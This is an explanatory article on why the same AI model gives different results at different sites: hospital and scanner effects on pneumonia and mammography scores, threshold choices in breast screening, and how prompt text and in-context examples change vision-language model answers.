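One way to test this is with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Since it compares one image from each class, it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. If only the prevalence differed between two hospitals, a model would have the same AUC at both, apart from chance.

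Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia at one site could rank patients less accurately at another. The network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from the same hospital and 0.717 on X-rays from the NIH. A network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on X-rays from Mount Sinai. Neither network's AUC changed significantly at a third site, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out a real decline. The prevalence correction cannot recover the lost AUC because it keeps all patients in the same order.

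The hospitals differed in both their patients and their labels. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the gap between the 34.2% and 1.2% pneumonia rates therefore reflects how people wrote and labelled reports, and a clinic that multiplied its outputs by the ratio of these rates would be correcting partly for that difference.

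Prevalence estimation can also fail when definitions differ. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes patient groups whose annotation standards included different sets of tumour subtypes. The estimation procedures it tests, including one descended from the 2002 method, could not detect from the data that one group's standard lacked a class. The paper concludes that this information has to come from each group's documentation.

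The assumption can fail even within one hospital. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate each patient's risk of disease before the X-ray. The image models had a markedly lower AUC among higher-risk patients. A plausible reason is that patients with a long medical history often have abnormal X-rays even when they don't have the disease. If so, moving a model to a clinic with sicker patients changes how X-rays without the disease look, as well as the prevalence.

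### Inconsistent benefits on cell images

In *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025), Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues tested the correction on 185,432 labelled cell images from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. They capped the number of training images per cell type at seven levels, from 256 to 16,384, which made rare types more common in training than in tissue. They then corrected the trained networks' outputs for the natural frequency of each type. The correction brought no improvement in 85 of 109 cases (78%).

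The researchers argue that the correction is unnecessary when a network separates the cell types well. They scored separation by how much more closely the network's internal representation of a cell resembled those of training cells of the same type than those of other types. The argument is sound in extreme cases. If the evidence favors one class by 10,000 to 1, the probability of that class is 99.99% at a prevalence of 50% and still 99% at a prevalence of 1%.

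The paper's data only weakly support using the separation score to decide when to correct. The score predicted which cases would benefit with an AUC of 0.610, not far above guessing, and the difference in average score between the two groups (0.396 and 0.353) was not statistically significant. The size of the mismatch in class frequencies was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.681, but in the opposite direction to what theory suggests. The cases that did not benefit had larger mismatches, a factor of 5.5 on average compared with 2.3 for those that did. The paper's headline claim that separation matters 412 times as much as the mismatch concerns overall accuracy scores and rests on comparing coefficients for quantities on different scales, so it is little help in deciding when to correct.

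This study altered the class balance within one collection of cells, so it shows that the correction can fail without any change of site, but not whether cells look alike at different hospitals. The correction may have failed partly because of how the training images were chosen. When a cell type exceeded its cap, the researchers kept the images that an earlier program had misclassified and experts had corrected, then filled the remaining places at random. The smaller training sets may therefore have held an unusual share of difficult cells, whereas Saerens and colleagues require that selection depend on the class alone. One of the networks also reached 77% accuracy on its training images but only 69% on held-out ones, so its probabilities may have been too confident for the correction to work well.

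### A prevalence learned from the hospital's own traces

In all of these cases, an operator supplied or estimated the new prevalence. A network can also learn each hospital's prevalence by itself if it is trained on images from several hospitals and the images reveal where they were taken.

Zech and colleagues investigated this in 2018 with 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They first trained a network to identify the hospital. On new images, it was correct for 99.95% of X-rays from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.59% from Indiana. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing it would not have hidden the hospital, because the network could identify it from most regions of the image alone. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's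 inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours.

When prevalence differs this much, knowing a patient's hospital helps predict pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Much of its performance on the combined set therefore came from comparing patients across hospitals.

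This is suggestive, but a network that can learn to identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, the researchers built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals combined | AUC in Indiana |
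|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its results improved on the combined set, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, but were lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because of the 39 cases, but the improvement on the combined set is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

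More recent work has found similar traces in other collections and newer models. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could easily tell four widely used public collections of chest X-rays apart. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on the embeddings of large general-purpose medical models, the lists of numbers they use to represent each image. The classifier was 85.7% accurate at identifying the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options and 46.6% accurate at identifying the institution from 37. A diagnostic system built on such models would therefore have this information available, but the results don't show that any particular system uses it.

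The network infers this kind of prior from the image itself. If a patient's X-ray from Mount Sinai goes to an Indiana clinic for a second opinion, the network may still apply something like the Mount Sinai pneumonia rate, because the pixels contain traces of the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Two deployments could also disagree about the X-ray if one of them crops the corners or reverses inverted colours beforehand, since this changes the clues to the hospital even though the lungs are the same.

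The standard correction can also be wrong when an X-ray contains hidden clues to its hospital. In the Mount Sinai and NIH collections combined, about 10.3% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. An engineer at Mount Sinai might therefore correct the jointly trained network from 10.3% to the local 34.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. But if the network's output already reflects the hospital, it could be 34.2% for an X-ray whose lungs give no evidence either way. The correction would then raise the probability to 70% by counting Mount Sinai's prevalence twice.

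## A mammogram score judged against different recall thresholds

Breast-screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. Software that reads mammograms typically gives each woman's images a score, which the programme compares with its recall threshold. A score of 25 out of 100 would lead to recall in a programme with a threshold of 23, but not in one with a threshold of 37.

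Programmes usually use past mammograms to choose a threshold, which is separate from the model's weights. To flag 5% of women, for example, a programme can look up the score that 5% of women reached last year. The same threshold will flag about 5% next year only if the scores have a similar distribution. A new scanner or a change in which women attend can alter that distribution and therefore the percentage flagged.

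### Three scanners in one Swiss programme

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested ProFound AI, a commercial program from iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The women were aged 50 to 69 and attended six screening sites in 2022 and 2023. Radiologists had found 115 of the 130 cancers in the data at screening. The other 15 were interval cancers, found within a year of a mammogram that the radiologists had judged unsuspicious.

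The researchers set each threshold at the score with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They did this first for all the mammograms together, which gave a general threshold of 23, and then for each make of scanner.

| Scanner | Mammograms | Cancers | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Scanner's own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
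|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 74 | 23.5% | 67 (90.5%) | 37 | 12.9% | 65 (87.8%) |
| Philips | 5,764 | 35 | 5.0% | 23 (65.7%) | 16 | 8.4% | 27 (77.1%) |
| GE | 5,136 | 21 | 22.7% | 19 (90.5%) | 30 | 17.2% | 19 (90.5%) |
| All | 22,673 | 130 | 18.6% | 109 (83.8%) | 37, 16 or 30 | 12.7% | 111 (85.4%) |

For the Siemens scanner, both thresholds apply to the same scores for 11,773 mammograms, so the drop in the share flagged, from 23.5% to 12.9%, comes entirely from the change in threshold. About 1,250 women, two of whom had cancer, had scores from 23 to 36, which only the general threshold flags.

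The better threshold depends on how many false alarms a programme would accept to find one more cancer. Raising the threshold from 23 to 37 avoided about 625 false alarms for each additional cancer missed. The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With 74 cancers among 11,773 women, this makes one missed cancer as bad as about 158 false alarms, so 37 scores higher on the index. A programme that would accept 1,000 false alarms to find one more cancer should prefer 23. Two programmes with different priorities could therefore make opposite decisions about the same mammogram without either miscalculating.

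Changing the threshold had different effects on the other scanners. Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 flagged about 200 more women and found four more cancers, or one for every 50 extra women. Raising the GE threshold to 30 flagged about 280 fewer women and missed no additional cancers.

### How few cancers fix a threshold

The Youden index can peak only at a threshold that equals the score of a woman with cancer. From any other threshold, a one-point increase clears some healthy women without missing any more cancers. The GE threshold of 30 must therefore be the score of at least one of the 21 women with cancer. With so few, the threshold could easily have been different if other women had attended that year.

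Blum and colleagues also tested the thresholds on the same mammograms they had used to choose them, because there were too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test. This probably makes the separate thresholds look better than they would on mammograms from other women. The overall gain of two detected cancers could easily be due to chance. The drop in the flagged share from 18.6% to 12.7% is stronger evidence because it is based on more than 22,000 women.

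### A scanner that stayed poor after adjustment

Mammograms from the Philips scanner had a median score of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. A score of 25 put a woman in the top 5% on the Philips scanner but only in the top quarter on the Siemens one. A radiologist who reads images from both without knowing this could wrongly dismiss a suspicious Philips image because of its low score.

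There were 6.1 known cancers per 1,000 mammograms on the Philips scanner and 6.3 on the Siemens one, so prevalence doesn't explain the gap. Cancers that radiologists found at screening had a median score of 28 on Philips, 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE. The average Philips score was still about 10 points lower after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous breast surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening.

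Even with a separate threshold for Philips images, the software missed eight of the 35 Philips cancers, and radiologists had found all eight. The programme's usual process, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus conference discusses any that either finds suspicious, had caught 33 of the 35. On Siemens images, the software found 65 cancers and the radiologists found 62. Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips scanner remained poor, and that a programme may have to stop using the software on such a device.

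That conclusion is reasonable as a precaution, but the evidence for it is limited. With 35 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The comparison also favours the radiologists, since most of the known cancers are known only because the radiologists found them. A threshold below 16 might have caught some of the eight missed cancers, but with more false alarms.

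The researchers suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the training set of about 6 million images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. Differences in image quality or in how the raw images were processed could also have contributed. Manufacturers use different detectors and different algorithms to turn raw images into pictures that radiologists can read (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*).

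Two scanners would produce different pixel arrays for the same woman, as two phone cameras would for the same scene. Replacing a Siemens scanner with a Philips one therefore changes the image the model receives, whereas moving the Siemens threshold changes only the decision made from the score. A new threshold can compensate for a scanner that lowers all scores equally, but not for one whose images make it harder for the model to tell cancers from healthy tissue, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the scores are ranked.

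### A silent trial in London

In a silent trial, software processes patients' images as they arrive, but its results don't affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers first tested the system on past mammograms, most of them from 2015 and 2016, from 115,973 women at five screening services. They then ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024.

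Each service had its own threshold, but the model's weights stayed the same. Xi and Golden (2026) say the thresholds were set separately to adjust for local differences in the women screened and in working practices (*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, an account from Google). For each service, the researchers used older mammograms from women who were not in the test data to choose the threshold with the highest sensitivity that the service could tolerate clinically and operationally.

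After about two weeks of the silent trial, the researchers reviewed the thresholds. They didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate, the share of women the system would have recalled. They wanted it to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first human reader's. They also wanted the predicted share of cases going to arbitration, where a panel makes the final decision, to stay below 2.5 times the usual share. The recall rate was well above its limit at both services, so the researchers raised the thresholds.

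| Service | System, initial threshold | First reader, same period | System, adjusted threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought service 1 to the edge of the target, but service 2 was still more than 5 points above its first reader. Two weeks of data also gave only a rough estimate of recall rates. Service 1 had 1,358 cases in the first period, so sampling error alone could move its recall rate of 11.3% by about 1.7 points in either direction. That is small compared with the initial 7.5-point excess, but almost as large as the researchers' 2-point target margin.

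The recall rate is practical for monitoring because it is available immediately, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A programme can lower the rate to any target by raising the threshold, and it finds out only later whether any of the women it no longer recalls had cancer.

### Why the ranking can hold while decisions change

When Kelly and colleagues scored each breast separately and defined cancer the same way in the past data and the silent trial, the AUC was 0.98 in both. As with the pneumonia models, the AUC measures only how well the scores rank cases with the disease above those without it, but a recall decision depends on the values of the scores.

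Suppose two women with cancer score 40 and 60, and four healthy women score 5, 10, 20 and 45. The woman with cancer has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 30 flags three of the six women. If a new scanner adds 15 points to every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold of 30 now flags four women. Raising the threshold to 45 restores the original three decisions.

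The AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. Each threshold corresponds to one point on that curve. In the example, the new scanner doesn't change the curve, but the threshold of 30 now corresponds to a different point on it.

If only some scores shift, a single threshold for everyone works less well. A woman with cancer who scored 28 on the Philips scanner in St. Gallen would rank below a healthy woman who scored 35 on the Siemens scanner. No single threshold could classify both correctly, but separate thresholds of 16 for the Philips scanner and 37 for the Siemens scanner would.

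The stable AUC in London is good evidence that the system could still rank the cancers that human readers find, but weaker evidence about other cancers. The silent trial, which included only 73 cancers, followed women for three months, so a cancer that only the software spotted would probably have counted as a false alarm. The short follow-up matters because the system's sensitivity on the older mammograms was 91.3% when the researchers counted only cancers found at that screening, but 54.1% when they counted all cancers found within 39 months.

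### Separating the threshold from the women screened

The recall rates before and after the adjustment in London come from different women, so the new threshold may not explain the whole change. Between the two periods, the first reader's recall rate rose at service 1 and fell at service 2, and cancer was more common among the women in the second period.

Because the system stores a score for each mammogram, researchers can also apply the old threshold to women screened after the threshold changed. Kelly and colleagues plot the weekly results under both thresholds. The two curves use the same images and scores, so any gap between them in a given week is due to the threshold. Any change over time in the old threshold's curve must come from the women, their images or chance.

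For example, suppose the old threshold would have recalled 12.3% of the women screened at service 1 in the later period. The change in who was screened would then have raised the recall rate by 1 point, from 11.3% to 12.3%, and the new threshold would have lowered it by 5.6 points, to 6.7%. A before-and-after comparison shows a drop of only 4.6 points, so it would understate the effect of the threshold.

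Kelly and colleagues attribute the high initial recall rates partly to the eight years between the data they used to set the thresholds and the silent trial. Scanners had changed in that time. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Human readers had also become more specific, especially at service 2, and because the target was tied to their recall rate, it became harder to meet. The researchers expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate changes, but say large changes in how scanners produce images may require retraining the model.

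### Several thresholds in one clinic

A clinic can also apply different thresholds to the same score for different purposes. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system called Mia on 10,889 women in Aberdeen, Scotland. Mia's maker supplies six preset thresholds, and the study used four of them.

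In one role, Mia checked for cancers the human readers had missed. If the readers decided against recall but Mia's score was above the threshold, senior readers looked at the mammogram again. In another role, which the researchers only simulated, Mia replaced the second reader whenever the first reader decided against recall and Mia's score was below the threshold. The study's main plan used a lower threshold for this role, so that Mia would clear fewer women. A mammogram with a score between the two thresholds would count as suspicious in the second role but not in the first.

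The extra check flagged 1,345 mammograms that the human readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. At the next higher threshold, the check would have flagged 896 mammograms, and the senior readers would have recalled 45 women, 10 of whom had cancer. The choice between these two thresholds therefore changed the system's output for 449 mammograms, including one from a woman with cancer.

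The Aberdeen thresholds came from older mammograms at the same site. Mia's maker recommended recalibrating them before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this. At the threshold for the extra check, Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a scanner software update may explain the difference. Sampling error for this many women is about 0.7 percentage points, so a real change in the women, scanners or software seems more likely than chance. The researchers postponed any further changes to the scanners until after the study.

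### From a flag to a recall

In most of these programmes, a person would review any mammogram the software flagged before a woman was recalled. The Swiss figures count every flagged woman as recalled, although Blum and colleagues say that doing this in practice would be neither ethical nor legal. Even with separate thresholds, the software flagged 12.7% of women. The programme's radiologists had discussed about half as many, 6.3%, in consensus conferences and then recalled 3.1%.

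The rules for human review also differ. Some of the NHS services in Kelly and colleagues' study sent a case to arbitration only when the two readers disagreed, while others did so whenever either reader wanted a recall. If the software and the human reader both flagged a woman, she would go straight to further tests at the first kind of service, but at the second kind an arbitration panel could still decide against the tests. Xi and Golden report that in a companion study, arbitrators overruled the system's correct recommendation to recall 93 women with cancer.

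The effect of AI on recall therefore varies between programmes. A systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It concludes that whether recall rises or falls appears to depend on the threshold and the handling of disagreements, "not on the algorithm". The Philips results in St. Gallen suggest that the algorithm matters too, since one that gives much lower scores to images from one make of scanner than another will also change who gets recalled.

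## A picture shown to a vision-language model with different text

A vision-language model receives text along with every picture, and two products that run the same model rarely send it the same text. Each product's software adds the company's standing instructions, often called a system prompt, to every request. The text also includes the user's wording, the earlier conversation and, in a hospital, the patient's notes. This side information can change the answer even when the pixel array and the weights are the same. Random sampling can also change the answer, so comparing the effects of two texts requires knowing how much the answers vary when an identical request is repeated.

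### How image pieces and words become one sequence

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied two models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, that combine pictures and words in the usual way:

1. A network called the vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers that describe their content.
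2. A projection step converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. Each converted list is an image token.
3. The software puts the image tokens and the word tokens into one sequence, for example standing instructions, then image, then question.
4. The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token updates its own numbers with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, a process called attention.
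5. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers of the final token to compute the probability of every possible next token.

In many of these models, attention runs only backwards, so a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. If h(i, l) stands for the numbers of token i after layer l, then:

h(i, l + 1) = F(h(1, l), …, h(i, l))

Suppose the standing instructions take up tokens 1 to 20, the image tokens 21 to 276 and the question tokens 277 to 290. Every layer calculates the image tokens' representations using the instructions but not the question or anything after it. New instructions can therefore change these representations. Changing the question does not affect any of the 256, apart from rounding differences between serving software. It can change only what information later tokens take from them.

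When image tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, a model may represent the same scan differently at two hospitals that put different standing instructions before it. Doctors at one hospital who ask different questions after the scan may get different answers, but the model's representation of the scan stays the same. Patient notes can change that representation if the software inserts them before the scan, but can change only the answer if it inserts them after. Song and colleagues point out that some models require the image to come first, so text cannot affect the image tokens in those models unless the tokens can also attend forwards.

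### Text that changes the image tokens

Song and colleagues tested whether earlier text alters the image tokens by running the same image through the model several times and changing only the text before it. Most of their images showed two or three coloured shapes, and the text could be a question such as how many shapes were red, whether there was a circle, or which shape was above the green square. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from an object's image tokens alone, whether the question was about that object. Its accuracy was about 50% in the early layers, no better than guessing, and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the earlier text was empty or only listed the objects, accuracy stayed at 50% in every layer, so the difference came from the question and not from the mention of an object.

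A difference that a classifier can detect may still have no influence on the answer. The researchers therefore calculated how an object's tokens changed, on average, when the text asked about it, and added that change to the tokens of other objects. In one example, the text asked how many green shapes were in a picture that contained one. After the researchers added the change to the tokens of a blue cross, the model answered "2". They repeated this kind of test on 1,000 examples that the model had first answered correctly. The answer flipped in about 60% of the counting examples and in nearly all of those from the other two tasks. Random changes of the same size flipped fewer answers. The change calculated from coloured shapes also worked on 100 everyday photographs.

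Earlier text also affected how strongly the tokens represented particular features. Telling the model to focus on shape strengthened the representation of each object's shape and hardly affected that of its colour, while telling it to focus on colour did the reverse. When the researchers froze the tokens of the relevant object partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer.

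This evidence comes from two fairly small models and mostly artificial pictures. The effect was useful in these experiments because it helped the model answer the question in the text. But it also means that two products with the same weights may represent identical pixel arrays differently if their standing instructions differ.

### Why the answer changes

A model may answer differently simply because the text contains a different question. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a patient with two tarsal coalitions, which are abnormal joins between bones in the foot. The model identified both but gave only one as its final diagnosis, probably because the prompt requested a single, specific diagnosis. A product whose prompt asked for every abnormality might well have reported both from the same images, but this was one case and nobody ran that comparison.

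Text can also add information that the image lacks. By convention, a chest X-ray shows the patient's right side on the left of the image. *MedGround* (2026) used a vision-language model to check annotated X-rays, and the model sometimes rejected correct annotations because it confused left and right. Adding a reminder of the convention to the prompt raised the share of left-right annotations that passed from 88.95% to 97.22%. A higher pass rate doesn't prove higher accuracy, since a checker that accepted everything would pass 100%. But the reminder is true, so a deployment without it has less information about the same X-ray.

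The third reason is that text can strengthen a learned association until it outweighs the picture. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach scene in which women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball. A model filling the gap in the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" may choose "volleyball", the more likely word given the caption alone. The caption acts like prior odds, so if it makes volleyball 50 times as likely as soccer, the picture has to favour soccer by more than 50 to 1 for the model to choose soccer.

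### Familiar objects with altered features

Learned associations can override a picture even when the question is neutral. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of familiar things with small alterations. Birds had three legs and mammals had five, the Adidas logo had four stripes, and national flags had a star or stripe too many or too few. Other pictures showed altered chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, or grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were similar to "How many legs does this animal have?"

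Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and on the altered animals it was 2.12%. About three quarters of all answers matched what the researchers had predicted from the familiar version or, in the grids, from the surrounding pattern. The extra legs were easy to see, since people who looked at the altered animals for two seconds counted correctly 93.75% of the time. GPT-5, tested later, scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals.

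The study's main comparison changed the image and kept the question the same, so it measured the strength of the associations rather than the effect of text. Other comparisons kept the image the same.

| Change | Same image? | Models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture instead of the original | No | All five | 100% | 17.05% |
| No background | No | All five | 17.05% | 38.14% |
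| Subject's name printed above the picture | No | All five | 17.05% | 12.56% |
| Instruction to answer only from what is visible | Yes | All five | 17.05% | 18.92% |
| Follow-up request to double-check the answer | Yes | All five | 17.05% | 19.75% |
| "Count the …" instead of "How many …" | Yes | All five | 16.45% | 17.65% |
| "Count the …" instead of "How many …" | Yes | Molmo 7B and 72B | 29.49% | 45.29% |

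Vo and colleagues also report that accuracy fell when they named the subject in the text prompt, which leaves the image untouched.

A cautious company might give its product the instruction to rely on the picture or the request to double-check, but neither helped much. Across five repeats of the original test with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, average accuracy varied by less than one point, so most of the gains are probably real. However, the request to double-check added only 0.36 points for o4-mini, which is within that variation.

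Wording mattered far more for the two Molmo models, which can mark objects with coordinates before counting them. They did this for 63% of questions that began with "Count" and for 39% of those that began with "How many". If two apps used the same Molmo weights but different wordings, their answers would differ on at least 16% of these pictures, averaged over the two models. The wordings aren't perfectly equivalent, because "How many legs does this animal have?" could also be a question about the species.

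A product's tools can also affect a model's answers. On the largest versions of the pictures, o4-mini answered 23.18% of questions correctly through OpenAI's API and 25.08% in ChatGPT, where it could run code to crop and enlarge the pictures. It used these tools on fewer than a third of the questions and answered 51.59% of those correctly, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The researchers also tested whether information about the extra leg is lost in the vision encoder or later. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. Another classifier, using the last layer of the language model, still reached 89.08%. The complete model was right only 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

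Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the classifiers trained on 5,598 pictures for this task and the complete model did not. The complete model also reached only 65.52% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, where it could not rely on what it knew about a familiar animal. Some of its errors on animals must therefore come from poor counting.

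### Models that pass the visual checks and still follow the wording

Fang and colleagues tried to separate failures to see from failures to use what the model has seen. They tested five models on 2,839 captions with a missing word: Gemma 3 in two sizes (4B and 12B), LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 in two sizes (4B and 8B), and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. For captions with a missing noun, they also asked yes-or-no questions about the same image. In the beach example, these checks were:

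- whether someone was playing soccer
- whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball
- whether the women were playing volleyball and the men soccer, where the right answer is no

To measure how strongly the wording alone favoured an answer, the researchers first ran each model without the image. They divided the probability of the model's preferred word by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. For example, if a model given only the text assigns "volleyball" a probability of 0.50 and the correct word, "soccer", 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1, the score is 0.50/0.505, or about 0.99.

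The table gives the share of captions that a model completed correctly, counting only cases in which it answered all the checks correctly.

| Model | Score below 0.99 | Score of 0.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% of 58 | 95.6% of 135 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% of 185 | 92.3% of 750 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% of 69 | 91.8% of 146 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 97.7% of 43 | 89.9% of 99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 92.6% of 54 | 90.5% of 116 |

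All five models did worse when the wording more strongly favored a particular completion, but only by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The largest difference comes from ten wrong completions out of 99 versus one out of 43, so chance could account for much of it. Even when the wording favored a completion most strongly, models that passed the checks completed about 92% of captions correctly. The images also differed between the groups, and those with highly predictable captions may be harder for other reasons.

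A second experiment did hold the image fixed. Fang and colleagues reworded captions so that they described the same things but favoured the wrong word less. In one caption, a woman "holding up" a mushroom to a girl became a woman holding it in front of her. The researchers made 100 pairs for each model and kept only those in which the model still passed the visual checks. The rewording could change the completed word, but because the researchers selected the pairs, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. They also acknowledge that the new phrasing might have affected the answer in some way other than by favouring the wrong word less.

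Most errors probably arise earlier. When Gemma 3 4B kept a wrong word suggested by the text despite seeing the picture, it still scored 92.9% on recognising the right object or activity and 87.5% on who was doing what. But it scored only 16.1% on rejecting the false alternative, compared with 59.8% when it corrected the word. It often accepted both descriptions, for example that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that misleading details in the picture play a large part. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern could be that the model tends to answer "yes", which was the right answer in the first two checks but the wrong one in the third.

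Text about the picture could also help. The researchers measured coverage, the fraction of visual details relevant to the missing word that already appeared in the caption. If the caption mentioned two of five such details, the coverage was 0.4. Higher coverage went with more correct completions in four of the five models. Fang and colleagues add that simple conflicts between text and picture mislead stronger models less often, so harder tests may be needed to detect the problem in them.

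### Examples in the prompt as a remedy

A company can put solved examples into the prompt before the user's picture, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". This method, called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. In a model where tokens attend to earlier tokens, the examples can affect both how the model represents the new picture and how it uses that representation to answer.

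*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 1,160 pictures, 510 of which contradicted a common expectation. The tasks were counting legs, naming colours and shapes, and judging the direction and relative position of objects. The researchers varied only the number of examples and kept the test pictures and instructions the same. Where they could, they used the same number of examples for each possible answer, so that a model couldn't gain by copying the most frequent answer.

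With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 percentage points on the pictures that contradicted expectations and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If one deployment of the 235B model used these examples and another used none, their answers would differ on at least 27% of the unusual pictures, even with the same weights and images. Models of about 30B parameters from five families all improved on the full set. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 69.9% to 79.6%, and Qwen3.5 27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5%.

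Wang and colleagues argue that the models could already read the pictures, and that the examples in the prompt kept learned expectations from overriding what the pictures showed. They labelled each image token by its apparent content, such as "peacock" or "leg". When the prompt included examples, the models gave less weight to tokens that supported the expected answer and more to those that supported the correct one. In a separate test without examples, blocking the tokens that supported the expected answer raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on counting from 40.9% to 58.8%, a larger gain than from blocking the same number of other tokens at random.

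The examples may also have made the models more likely to treat a picture as unusual. Where possible, half of the examples showed something unexpected, a far higher share than in most users' photographs. In the counting task, the 235B model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. If s is the share of altered animals among users' pictures, the examples improve overall accuracy only when 29.4s > 6.3(1 − s), or s is above about 18%. An app for holiday photographs would lose accuracy with these examples, while a tool for finding manipulated images might gain.

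The method also needs a model that can do the task. The 4B and 8B models gained less overall, and the 8B model lost 11.5 points on unusual object directions. Examples also didn't reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, and they made counting worse for some numbers.

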